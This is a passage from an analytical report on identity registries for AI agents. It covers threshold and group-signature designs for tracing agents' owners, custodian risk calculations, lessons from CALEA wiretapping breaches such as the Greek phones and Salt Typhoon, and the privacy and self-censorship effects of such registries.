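The rules for blocking all of a person's agents at once are also unfinished. The Center could technically do this alone, but its procedures require a formal request from an authorised government agency. He et al. have not settled which agencies qualify, whether a block covers credentials already in use, or how someone could appeal. Losing every agent could harm a person who depends on them for work more than being named would.

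A critic could conclude from these concessions that the system gives the state a clear view of what agents do while hiding people only from businesses. He and colleagues raise this criticism themselves, describing it as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that linking an agent is voluntary under present law, that businesses really are shut out, and that neither agency can identify anyone alone. But they accept that the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the tracing authority. Under their own framework, escrow should not be used where courts can't do that. They decline to say whether China meets this condition, which is the question that matters most to anyone in Lin's position.

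### Whether the system is running

The public launch was due in the third quarter of 2026. There seem to be no public reports confirming it, and no published figures for how many agents people have linked or how many names authorities have traced. He and his colleagues promised to publish these figures whether or not they were favourable, although government secrecy rules may require them to give some as rough ranges or leave them out. They also warned against treating a low number of traces as a success, because it could mean that few people use the system.

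Other Chinese schemes that started in 2026 could easily be confused with this one. In July, organisers issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in key industries under new national standards, according to Yicai (2026). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, began a trial of its own agent identity network in Beijing and extended it to Xiamen on 18 September, Xinhua reported. By October it was inviting companies, universities and developers to apply for access, according to Securities Times (2026).

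CNNIC launched another platform with Alibaba Cloud. IT168 (2026), a technology news site, describes a transparent log that prevents anyone from changing a registration unnoticed. The log resembles a public register of agents, though not necessarily of the people behind them. None of the announcements describes a record divided between the Ministry of Public Security and the State Information Center, so the 2,000 codes don't measure how many people use the divided system.

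### How a threshold scheme opens a name

In a threshold scheme, custodians who want to open a name without enough colleagues face a calculation they can't complete. The best-known method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides a secret number in a curve. Two points are enough to fix a straight line, but a parabola takes three. Suppose that the secret is 7 and the registry picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at *x* = 0:

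*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + *x*²

Each of five custodians receives one value, called a share, for *x* = 1 to 5. The shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three custodians can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two custodians can't, because for every possible secret there is a parabola that passes through both of their points. Real schemes use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so the size of a share doesn't reveal anything about the secret.

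In an agent registry, the secret would be a key that decrypts names. The custodians should never assemble the whole key, even for a lawful request, because anyone who then held it could decrypt every name. With threshold decryption, each custodian instead applies its share of the key to one encrypted name and returns a partial result, and three partial results together reveal only that name. He and colleagues cite a 2006 design by Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath in which only the law-enforcement agency learns the identity, so the custodians can approve a trace without learning whom it identifies.

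The agent could send the encrypted name with each purchase. It would encrypt the name separately for each shop and attach a proof that it is the one the registry verified. The shop would store the encrypted name. The custodians would hold only shares of the key, so they would have no list of agents to search by name. To find everything that Lin's agents had bought, an investigator would have to get the custodians to decrypt every name stored by every shop. This is an advantage over the Chinese files, which an investigator can search with two orders.

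He and colleagues concede that threshold schemes resist abuse better than their own design. They didn't use one because the ministry's existing service already separates names from the organisations that rely on it, and replacing that service would have meant rebuilding national infrastructure. They also cite the work of managing, replacing and recovering keys across many institutions, and the state would in practice still appoint the custodians.

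### Group signatures

A group signature proves that an agent is registered while keeping its identity sealed. Each registered agent has its own secret signing key, but a shop checks every signature with the same public key. If a million agents are registered, the shop learns only that one of them signed the order. In most such schemes, it also can't tell whether two orders came from the same agent.

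An "opener" with a special key can work out who signed. The registry can divide that key between custodians, just as it can a decryption key, so that three of five have to cooperate. According to He and colleagues, David Chaum argued as early as 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying everybody, and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya noted in 2001 that several parties could share the power to revoke anonymity.

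Where shops need to recognise returning agents, for example to ban them, the scheme would have to add something like pairwise pseudonyms.

An opener could also blame an innocent person. Many group signature schemes prevent this by requiring the opener to give a proof, checkable by a court, that the person it names signed. China's split has no equivalent proof for the trace itself. If the Center handed over the wrong reference number by mistake, the ministry would supply an innocent person's name, and neither agency would have enough information to notice the error.

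Secret openings are harder to prevent, since opening a signature does not change it. The Mutual Accountability Layer, a 2022 design that He and colleagues discuss, was motivated by the risk that an opener might improperly identify people without their knowledge. Dividing the key helps, because a corrupt custodian in a three-of-five scheme would need two accomplices, either of whom could report the attempt.

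### What extra custodians add

Suppose that each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, whether by a hacker or a dishonest employee, and that these events are independent. If one custodian holds everything, the chance of exposure is 5%. If an attacker needs both of two, it is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. In general, if any *k* of *n* custodians can open a name and each is compromised with probability *p*:

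exposure = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* custodians from *n*. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances that four or five are compromised brings the total to about 0.12%.

Custodians can also be unavailable when needed, because they lose keys, suffer outages or don't answer letters. Suppose each is independently unavailable 10% of the time. If both of two custodians must respond, a lawful trace works in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. If any three of five are enough, it fails only when at least three are unavailable at once.

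| Custodians needed | Chance of exposure | Chance that a lawful trace fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring both of two custodians, as in China's split, makes exposure 20 times less likely than with one custodian but nearly doubles the failures. Requiring any three of five does better than two-of-two on both counts. Requiring all five makes secrecy almost perfect, but the registry then fails victims two times in five.

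Part of this ranking can reverse over time. A custodian with a 5% annual risk of compromise has a 40% chance of being compromised at least once in ten years. If stolen shares stay valid, an attacker can collect them slowly, and the chance of exposure over the decade is 16% for two-of-two and 32% for three-of-five. The three-of-five scheme is riskier because the attacker needs shares from only three of the five custodians and can wait for whichever ones turn out to be careless.

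The custodians can prevent this by replacing their shares each year. They choose a new random curve that hides the same secret, so old shares cannot be combined with new ones. If the attacker has to start again each year, the ten-year figures fall to 2.5% and 1.2%. A law that required five custodians but did not require them to replace their shares could leave people less safe than one that required two.

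### When one government can order them all

All of these figures assume that the custodians fail independently, but a government with authority over all of them can demand every share with a single order. If the custodians obey, the probability of identification is 100%, whether there are one, two or five of them.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the government will misuse its power in this way. The total risk is then 2% plus 98% of the exposure calculated before, which comes to 6.9% with one custodian, 2.2% with two-of-two and 2.1% with three-of-five. Adding a second custodian is still well worth it because it keeps out thieves, but going from two to five adds hardly any protection, since most of the remaining risk comes from the government. A bug in software that all five custodians use would limit the benefit of extra custodians in the same way.

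A government can uncover a name without controlling every custodian. The next table shows its chance of uncovering a name in a three-of-five scheme if it can order some custodians to cooperate and each of the others has a 5% chance of having been compromised.

| Custodians the government can order | Others it still needs | Chance that it can open a name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 5 | 0.12% |
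| 1 | 2 of 4 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 14% |
| 3 or more | None | 100% |

A government that can give orders to two custodians has a better chance of uncovering a name than a thief would have against a single sealed database. Describing a scheme as "three of five" is therefore not very informative without naming the five. If all five are in one country, its parliament can pass a law that binds them all, even if they seem as independent of one another as a privacy regulator, a court registry, a university, a bank and a telecoms company.

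Domestic custodians still offer some protection against their own government. Each can challenge an order in court, demand to see the paperwork or resign in public. He et al. make a similar point about China's two agencies, whose separation leaves records that an entirely technical process might not. These safeguards are most useful against officials who act without authority, and do little against a government that has changed the law and isn't embarrassed about it.

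### Custodians in different countries

If each of the five custodians were in a different country, no government could directly order more than one of them. In the table, that reduces the chance of an improper opening to 1.4%, provided the five governments don't help one another. Close allies may well do so, and three of them would be enough to open the record.

The arrangement would also slow lawful tracing. The shop's court would need answers from any three of the foreign custodians, each under its own law. If each custodian refused or failed to answer 30% of the time, the trace would fail in 16% of cases, compared with 30% if a single foreign custodian held the whole record. The trace would take as long as the third-fastest answer. That delay is tolerable for a lost laptop but much less so for an agent still attacking a hospital, unless the registry has already suspended the agent's credential.

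Governments may not agree to depend on foreign custodians. A country could require that a full copy of its residents' names stay within its borders and under its control. It could then identify those residents without the other custodians, however carefully the rest of the scheme divides the key.

It is easier to verify an agent's registration across borders than to trace who is behind it. A shop in Spain could check a signature from a Chinese registry if it had the right public key. China is encouraging this. CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud advertise that an agent can register once on their platform and be verified by anyone in the world, and the organisers of the 2,000 identity codes have published their standards in English and plan Russian and Arabic versions. But if the agent defrauded the shop, the shop would need a Chinese authority to find out who registered it. He and colleagues note that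 this would take either agreements between countries to recognise each other's agent identities or a separate mechanism that belonged to no country, and neither exists yet.

They also expect a country with strong courts to refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the requests meet its own standard of due process. As a result, they predict that the agent economy will divide between these two groups of countries. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, and they would test it by looking at which countries sign recognition agreements with each other.

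Judging a single request may be harder than judging a country. Suppose a prosecutor in a country that jails journalists asks a German custodian to say who is behind an agent accused of fraud. The agent may have bought a laptop with a stolen card, or it may have published documents about a minister. A German court could demand the signed record of the action, which should show whether it was a purchase or a publication. The court could also ask whether the action would be a crime in Germany, much as courts do with extradition requests.

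A government could get around the first check by finding an innocent purchase that the journalist's agent had made from a local shop, obtaining the genuine signed record and calling the purchase fraudulent. The signature would be valid because the agent did make the purchase. The German court would therefore need evidence of the fraud itself, such as a complaint from the cardholder, and even that might be forged. The court would also have little reason to trust the government's promise to use the name only for the fraud case, since the government would already have lied about the case.

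Refusing every request from such a country would be safer for journalists, but it would abandon honest shopkeepers there. A custodian could instead forward the shop's claim to the principal without releasing a name. The principal could repay the money or contest the claim in a German court, and the custodian could suspend the agent if the principal did neither. The shop might get its €1,400 back without its government learning who had paid.

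The opposite case offers fewer options. If an agent registered in the country with weak courts defrauds a German shop, and that country won't help, the shop may start to refuse agents registered there or demand a deposit from them. Much of the burden would fall on the honest people who live there, including journalists with good reasons to use a foreign service that no longer accepts their agents.

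## Giving police and courts access: lessons from CALEA wiretapping

Someone has to receive, check and answer requests from police and courts for the names in an agent registry, whoever holds them. American phone companies have long done this for wiretaps, and since 1994 a federal law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), has required them to build their networks to support it. CALEA's history is useful here because intruders have since broken into the systems that answer such requests.

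### What carriers have to build

Before CALEA, police could already get a court order for a wiretap, and phone companies already had to help. But the FBI worried that digital switches and features such as call forwarding would prevent the companies from doing so. CALEA gave police no new power to wiretap. Congress wanted to preserve "a narrowly focused capability" for authorised intercepts, protect privacy and avoid holding back new technology, according to 3GPP's *Requirements of CALEA* (2002), a telecoms industry document.

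The law's central section, reproduced in OpenJurist's *47 USC 1002*, says a carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them "to the exclusion of any other communications". The carrier must also be able to supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers the subscriber dials, and send everything to a location off its premises. It must do all this without alerting the subscriber or exposing other customers' calls. Courts can fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for failing to comply.

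CALEA also restrains the police. They can't dictate how a carrier designs its equipment. Nobody may start an interception on a carrier's premises without both legal authority and the active involvement of a carrier employee, so the police can't do it alone.

### From a court order to a copied call

A federal wiretap in an ordinary criminal case goes roughly like this:

1. With a senior official's approval, a prosecutor applies to a judge. The application has to show probable cause that somebody is committing one of a list of serious crimes, and explain why ordinary methods have failed or would fail.
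2. The judge signs an order that lasts up to 30 days and can be extended.
3. The police serve the order on the carrier, and an employee activates the intercept.
4. The network copies the target's communications and sends the copy to the police, who must avoid recording conversations that have nothing to do with the case.
5. Within 90 days of the end of the wiretap, the target normally receives a notice about it, though the judge can postpone this.

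Police who want only the numbers that a phone calls and receives can use a pen register or trap-and-trace order, which requires much less than a wiretap order. A government attorney certifies that the information is relevant to an investigation, and the judge doesn't have to find probable cause. A request for the name behind an agent looks more like a request for phone numbers than a wiretap, because it reveals who was involved but not what they said. A legislature that copied existing law could easily apply the weaker standard to tracing agents, even though a name combined with a shop's attribution records may reveal a great deal.

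### Broadband, internet calls and encryption

CALEA originally covered phone companies. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, its definition of a carrier excludes companies "insofar as they are engaged in providing information services". In 1994, that exclusion seemed to cover the internet.

But the definition also lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) add any service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, if doing so is in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used that clause to add broadband providers and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2006, and the companies had until May 2007 to comply. Congress never voted on the extension. EFF (2024), which opposed the extension, argues that the internet is more open and changeable than the phone system and that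 building wiretaps into it makes its users easier to attack.

CALEA's treatment of encryption is more restrained. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. If only the customers have the keys, the carrier can comply by handing over the encrypted communications. Congress therefore didn't require escrowed keys when it passed the law, although the government was promoting them that same year. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) notes that officials now call encryption that only customers can undo "warrant-proof encryption".

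The same principle would suit a registry. A custodian would have to hand over the names it holds when it receives a valid order, but a service that never collected names wouldn't have to redesign its systems to collect them. This rule would also limit the registry's usefulness, since agents outside the registry couldn't be traced through it.

### What wiretaps deliver

American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps that ended in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. About half were federal. The total fell 24% from 2,297 in 2024, largely because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog that year. Drugs were the most serious offence listed in just over half of the applications.

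| What the courts counted | 2025 | What the figure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wiretaps authorised | 1,735 | Foreign-intelligence wiretaps and most pen registers |
| Arrests | 5,633 | Whether police would have made them anyway |
| Convictions | 503 | Cases that courts had not yet decided |
| Average cost | $92,963 | More than half of the wiretaps, which had no cost data |
| Wiretaps with messages police could not decrypt | 486 | Whether other evidence was enough |

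The 503 convictions understate how productive the wiretaps were, because trials take time. In 2025 prosecutors also reported 1,217 convictions from wiretaps that had ended in earlier years. The 5,633 arrests may make wiretaps look more productive than they are, since a single Florida court circuit accounted for 869 of them and the police must already have had a good deal of evidence to get the orders. Measuring what the wiretaps added would require comparing these cases with similar ones without wiretaps.

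The figures also don't measure the effect of CALEA itself. Police tapped phones before 1994, and the courts don't record how many of today's wiretaps would be impossible without equipment built for wiretapping.

The count is also incomplete. For 329 of the authorised wiretaps, the courts had heard from the judge but had no data from the prosecutor. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder notes that prosecutors and judges have criticised the annual report as outdated and incomplete, though it is the only regular account that isn't anecdotal.

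The largest omission from U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) is surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to AT&T's *Transparency Report*, the company received fewer than 500 demands under the Act for the content of communications in the first half of 2025, but they targeted between 15,000 and 15,999 "customer selectors", which are identifiers such as phone numbers. One person can have several selectors, so this isn't a count of people. Even so, the number of selectors targeted at one company in six months was about nine times the number of criminal wiretaps reported nationwide in a year.

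Investigators now encounter encryption in far more wiretaps than in 2010, when Blaze found it in only six cases. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reported that state investigators encountered it in just seven in 2015. In 2025 state and federal investigators encountered it in 525 and failed to decrypt messages in 486 of those, or 28% of all authorised wiretaps. The problem that the FBI forecast in the early 1990s has arrived, but decades late. Police may also avoid requesting wiretaps that they expect to be useless, and the figures don't count those.

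This strengthens the argument for keeping records of who did what, because they remain useful when police can't read the messages. It also makes those records more tempting to spies and to police with a weak case.

### The Greek phones

According to EFF, unknown intruders listened in on the phones of more than 100 senior Greek officials, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. The phones were on Vodafone's Greek network.

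The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in IEEE Spectrum in 2007. Vodafone's Ericsson switches contained software for lawful interception, but Vodafone had not bought the additional system for ordering and logging intercepts. The intruders planted a program that used the interception software directly to copy the officials' calls to prepaid phones, so no intercept appeared in any official list.

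Vodafone learned of this only after it asked Ericsson to find out why some customers' text messages had failed to arrive. It then had the hidden program removed, which warned the listeners before investigators could locate them. Some access records that might have identified the intruders no longer existed. The Greek communications privacy authority later fined Vodafone €76 million.

The exposure in Greece was severe because strangers heard people's conversations live. CALEA did not apply there, but manufacturers build switches for many countries at once, so a function that some governments require can end up in networks where nobody is using or monitoring it.

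### Salt Typhoon

In October 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into American telecoms networks and might have reached the systems carriers use to answer wiretap orders. The group breached at least nine major carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026).

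In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that investigators concluded the breached systems included ones for lawful interception. The hackers were able to target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 presidential campaign.

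No public account establishes how much of the intercept systems the hackers saw at each carrier, or whether they got a full list of the people under surveillance. EFF warned that China might now know more than Americans do about whom their government spies on, which is possible but goes further than the official description. It is also unclear whether the hackers got into the networks through the intercept systems or found those systems once inside. In October 2024 Schneier guessed from the wording of one news story that they had attacked an intermediary between the government and the carriers. The later findings about nine carriers make this less likely as a full explanation.

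In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. In November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling, arguing that it was legally mistaken and that carriers had agreed to improve their security voluntarily. In September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill on telecoms security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). The bill, which they argued was necessary in light of Salt Typhoon, would create a working group to write best practices and a voluntary certificate for carriers (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*). If it passed, American carriers would still have to be able to intercept calls, but meeting the new security standards would be optional.

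A congressional investigation in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned telecoms firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier federal crackdowns. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This doesn't show that the firm helped the hackers, since internet traffic crosses many networks whose owners know nothing about it.

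### The FBI's own system

On 17 February 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual log entries on one of its internal systems. The system held results from pen registers and trap-and-trace orders, along with personal details of people under investigation, according to a notice to Congress obtained by the Associated Press (Newsday). The intruder got past the FBI's controls through a commercial internet provider's vendor.

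Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026) reports that senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident" on 23 March. Two people familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that the intruder had exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers.

The FBI uses the affected networks to manage wiretaps, but the information described in the notice is about who contacted whom. There is no public evidence that anyone took recordings, although some headlines made this sound like a hack of the FBI's wiretaps. The government has not publicly said who did it. The Wall Street Journal reported a suspected link to China, which Nextgov/FCW could not independently confirm.

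Phone numbers alone can be valuable. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that a foreign service could use them to work out whom to cut ties with or bring home.

In August 2026, attackers also used ransomware against the federal firearms agency, ATF, and reached a system with information about targets of investigations. In November, the FBI was reportedly investigating a breach of the National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country use to share warrants and other records (Greig (2026), in *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center*). The FBI had not confirmed the breach.

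### Was the mandate to blame?

EFF concludes from Salt Typhoon that no back door lets in only the good guys. Defenders of lawful access can reply that the carriers' networks were badly secured, and that hackers who can break into nine carriers will find something worth stealing with or without an intercept system.

A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA is good evidence for this reply. It warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecoms networks. CISA kept it from the public for four years, until the privacy group EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit. Senator Ron Wyden thinks earlier publication would have given Congress time to pass security rules that could have prevented the hacks. That may be too optimistic. One weakness the report covers is SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to communicate with one another. Two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers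 did not use SS7 to get into the American networks, though one said they had used it for early reconnaissance.

The reply also fits much of what Salt Typhoon took. Carriers keep call records for billing, so they would have lost them to the hackers even without CALEA. They would also have had a list of wiretap orders, since they had to help the police before 1994 and presumably kept paperwork. But that paperwork could not be used to intercept a call. CALEA required carriers to maintain a system that could pick out one subscriber's calls and send a copy elsewhere. Poor security made a break-in likely, and the mandate helped determine what an intruder could do once inside.

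The Greek case is harder for defenders to dismiss. Vodafone's security was poor, and it might have noticed the intercepts sooner if it had had the missing management system. Yet the intruders relied on an interception function that was already in the switches. Without it, they would have had to write their own. People this skilled might have managed that, but it would have taken more work and created more chances of being noticed. Vodafone wasn't using the function, so it bore this risk for no benefit.

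The FBI breach supports the defenders, because the FBI would store the results of its own surveillance under any law, so CALEA can't explain the breach. But the defenders may not welcome the implication that even a perfect registry custodian can't protect a name after releasing it to the police. The name is then held in a police system, and many police forces will have weaker security than the FBI.

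It is fair to require better security before building a registry, but what the registry can do would still be a concern. A law that makes every provider or custodian answer queries will cover some with poor security, so it should require all of them to meet a security standard before they receive any names.

### A list of traced agents

A registry's query system would hold at least two kinds of secret: the link between agents and principals, and the list of agents that investigators have asked about. That list can be sensitive even if it contains no names.

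Suppose a smuggling ring runs 40 purchasing agents under several straw registrants. It bribes a clerk at a custodian to look up the agents' identifiers in the list of past queries, which the clerk can do without accessing any registrant's name. If three of the identifiers appear, the ring knows which part of its business the police have noticed. It can then abandon those three agents and keep using the other 37.

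A custodian can reduce this risk by storing the list of queries separately from the registry, letting very few people read it, and moving entries into sealed storage when a case closes. It can record a court's order number without the reason for the investigation. The police can delete names that turn out to be irrelevant, so that their own systems don't slowly become a second registry.

The custodian needs to see which agent the police are asking about to check that it is the one in the court order. Cryptographers have designed databases that can answer a query without revealing it to the custodian, but these would prevent that check. A compromise is to let the custodian see the agent's identifier but not the name the query returns, as the threshold schemes described earlier allow.

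### One name or eight thousand

In the laptop case, the police start with one fraudulent order and ask for one name, whereas in a bulk search they start with a group. They might collect 8,000 attribution records from a website that organises a strike and ask who was behind each one. Or they might ask the registry to name everyone in a city who runs more than ten agents.

CALEA's central duty is designed around one subscriber at a time. A registry has no such natural limit, since a computer can answer 8,000 queries nearly as easily as one. An automated system could answer them all in a morning. If an employee had to spend 15 minutes checking each request, the 8,000 would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and someone would question the requests long before they were finished.

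Police also use wiretaps sparingly because the average one costs almost $93,000. If tracing an agent cost $20 in staff time, the same money would pay for more than 4,600 traces. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that police will trace agents as sparingly as they tap phones, and would have to set limits on tracing themselves.

The surest protection against bulk searches is software that can't run them. The Greek intruders used a function that Vodafone hadn't bought, so a bulk search tool that the custodian has built but promised not to use is a risk from the day it is installed. If the software accepts only one identifier and one order number per search, an intruder can't simply switch on a bulk search. This limit would sometimes slow honest investigators. If a fraudster used 30 pseudonyms at 30 shops, investigators would have to trace 30 identifiers separately, though a judge could approve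 all of them in a single order that listed each one.

### Who checks the log

The intrusion at the FBI came to light because somebody noticed abnormal log entries, while Vodafone in Greece lacked the system that would have recorded intercepts. A custodian needs to record every query and make it impossible to reveal a name without creating a record. In a threshold scheme, for example, each custodian's software could withhold its partial result until it had written the request to its own log. An intruder would then have to tamper with several logs in different places to hide a request.

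The people who keep logs can also tamper with them. An administrator who looks up a former partner's agents may be able to delete the log entry recording the search. To guard against this, the custodian can add to each entry a hash of the one before it and send the latest hash to an outside body every day. If the administrator later removes or changes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match, and the outside body can detect this without holding the log itself.

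Matching hashes show only that nobody has altered the log, which may still contain improper queries. An outside reviewer must compare the log with something the custodian doesn't control. American wiretap reporting already allows a rough comparison of this kind because judges and prosecutors report separately. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts could therefore report that prosecutors had supplied no data for 329 wiretaps in 2025 and 558 in 2024. Some reports arrived late or incomplete, and some prosecutors may have delayed theirs to protect continuing investigations.

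For a registry, the courts could send the reviewer a list of their orders, and the custodians could send a list of the names they opened. If the courts approved 412 names and the custodians opened 415, the reviewer would need to find out why the custodians opened three more. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the orders. The reviewer would need access to secret cases and should not report to the police or the custodians.

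### Safeguards and the failures they address

No single safeguard protects against all of these failures, and some would have made no difference in the cases above. Requiring a court order, for instance, does not stop hackers from breaking into the system.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A court order for each trace | Officials look up people without good reason | The judge approves weak requests |
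| A custodian's employee releases each name | A hacker with a police login opens names remotely | Someone deceives or bribes the employee |
| Rate limits | Bulk searches and stolen police accounts | Slow misuse stays under the limit |
| No bulk search function | An intruder switches on a tool nobody watches | An intruder copies the whole database |
| A separate, sealed list of queries | Criminals or spies learn whom police are investigating | The police lose their own copy |
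| Outside review of logs | Insiders hide improper openings | Someone opens names outside the system |
| Later notice to the principal | Nobody affected can object | A judge keeps postponing the notice |
| Published counts | Tracing becomes routine without public debate | One serious abuse disappears in the total |

Requiring a court order may block fewer requests than people expect. The Washington Times (2016) noted that judges reported authorising more than 4,000 wiretap applications in 2015 and denying none. This doesn't prove that judges approve everything, since prosecutors may drop weak applications or rewrite them after a judge objects. But court orders shouldn't be the only safeguard when judges seem never to refuse them. Their main value may be that an officer has to give a signed, written reason.

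Getting a judge's approval also takes time, so in some emergencies American wiretap law lets police start listening and apply for an order within 48 hours. A registry would need this exception less often, because it can suspend a dangerous agent at once without naming anyone. If a life depended on knowing the name, the custodian could release it and require the police to justify the request to a judge within 48 hours.

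A rate limit is most useful for detecting misuse. Suppose each police account can request five names a day. A thief who steals a login gets five names on the first day instead of thousands, but could still collect 1,250 over 250 working days. The custodian also needs to watch for unusual patterns, such as an officer in a rural station who suddenly asks about agents used by journalists. It should call the officer back on a number it already has, since a request from a stolen account will look genuine.

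Notifying people that police have obtained their name from the registry lets them complain, and it exposes mistakes that no log would reveal. If a fraudster registers an agent in a student's name, for example, only the student can tell police that the agent isn't theirs. The registry could copy the wiretap rule and require notice within 90 days, counted from the release of the name. A judge could extend the deadline while an investigation continued, but should have to give new reasons each time so that the delay doesn't become permanent. People whom police have cleared should also be notified, because they are the least likely to learn in court that they were traced.

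Readers learn little from vague counts. By law, AT&T may report the national security demands it receives only in ranges, so demands could rise from 10 to 490 while the table still showed "0 to 499". Virginia's yearly report on intercept orders is a better model because it covers applications, refusals, arrests, convictions by offence and costs (Virginia General Assembly's *Annual Report on the Number of Applications for Intercept Orders* (2025)). A registry should publish the number of names released as well as the number of orders, because one order can cover many people. It should also publish how often a name led to the person responsible, how often it led to someone else, and how often the police could have found the same name in a provider's records.

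## Anonymity, self-censorship and new uses of the register

Strict rules on police access can prevent improper searches of an agent registry, but people may still change their behaviour because the registry exists. Someone may avoid asking their agent a question if they think the state could one day learn about it. How reasonable that fear is depends on what the registry and the services that deal with agents store.

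### What the records could reveal

Suppose a nurse, Mara, uses one agent for everything. In a single week it books her an appointment at a fertility clinic, signs her up to a trade union and sends a newspaper documents about unsafe staffing at her hospital. The table shows what a government could learn from different combinations of records.

| What the government can read | Her health | Her politics | The newspaper's source |
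| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A register of agents and names | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| The register and its log of credential checks | Her agent contacted a fertility clinic | Her agent contacted a union | Her agent contacted the newspaper that day |
| The register and the services' attribution records | Which appointment she booked | That she joined | Which documents she sent |

The registry would collect the log in the second row if services checked with it at each visit that an agent's credential was still valid. The registry holds no more in the third row than in the first. The clinic, the union and the newspaper hold everything else, and the registry supplies the name that connects their records.

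A register of names can be revealing by itself if its entries describe the agents. Anyone who reads that an agent is certified to give immigration advice can guess something about its owner. Agents that deal with other agents also expose their owners' contacts. If union members' agents arrange meetings between them and keep signed records, investigators who seize one member's records could use the register to identify everyone the member met.

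Journalists' sources have the most to lose from a registry. Suppose Mara uses an AI agent to send a hospital's documents to a newspaper under a pseudonym, and hackers later publish the newspaper's records. The hospital could do little with the pseudonym alone, but if there is a registry, anyone who can get the matching entry opened can identify Mara. A newspaper that wants to protect its sources should therefore accept documents from unregistered agents and keep no record of which agent sent them, if the law allows it.

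### Does verifying an agent mean watching it?

One objection to agent IDs is that verification becomes mass surveillance under an authoritarian government. On this view, an ID should show that an agent is safe, so the issuer has to examine the agent's model, the information it can draw on and the instructions it receives, since all three affect its behaviour. For a personal agent, the information and instructions include details of its owner's illnesses, travel plans and relationships. A liberal democracy might restrict what the issuer did with these details, but most people live under other kinds of government, where the issuer would be keeping a central record of private life.

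Only some kinds of verification require the verifier to see what the agent does. A registry can establish who is behind an agent with an identity check and the agent's public key, without seeing the agent's instructions. In the system that He and colleagues describe, for example, the owner verifies their identity once and then registers each agent's public key. An evaluator can establish that a model is safe by testing it once, before anyone uses it. The issuer would need to see Mara's instructions only if it certified her particular agent, with its memory and its tasks. Such a certificate would be impractical as well as intrusive, because it would be out of date as soon as she asked for something new.

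Commercial practice is closer to what the objection describes. He and colleagues report that leading vendors register every agent, tie it to a verified sponsor and let the operator continuously audit what it does. This is reasonable for an employer checking its own agents. A state that copied the arrangement for personal agents would be choosing to create the system that the objection assumes.

The danger can be real even if the objection's premise is false. An authoritarian government could track people without the registry monitoring anyone. It can require every clinic, union and newspaper to demand a credential and keep a signed record of each request, then order them to hand over the records and the registry to supply the names. A law's rules on what services must record may therefore affect privacy more than what the registry checks at sign-up.

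People who make this argument may propose registering only business and government agents, and protecting personal ones unless a court orders disclosure. This would put the burden on institutions, which have more power than individuals. But the fraudster who bought a €1,400 laptop with a stolen card would have said the agent was personal, and a self-employed plumber may use one agent for both work and family. A duty based on what an agent does, such as making a large payment, would be harder to avoid than one based on its type of owner.

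### Measuring what people stop doing

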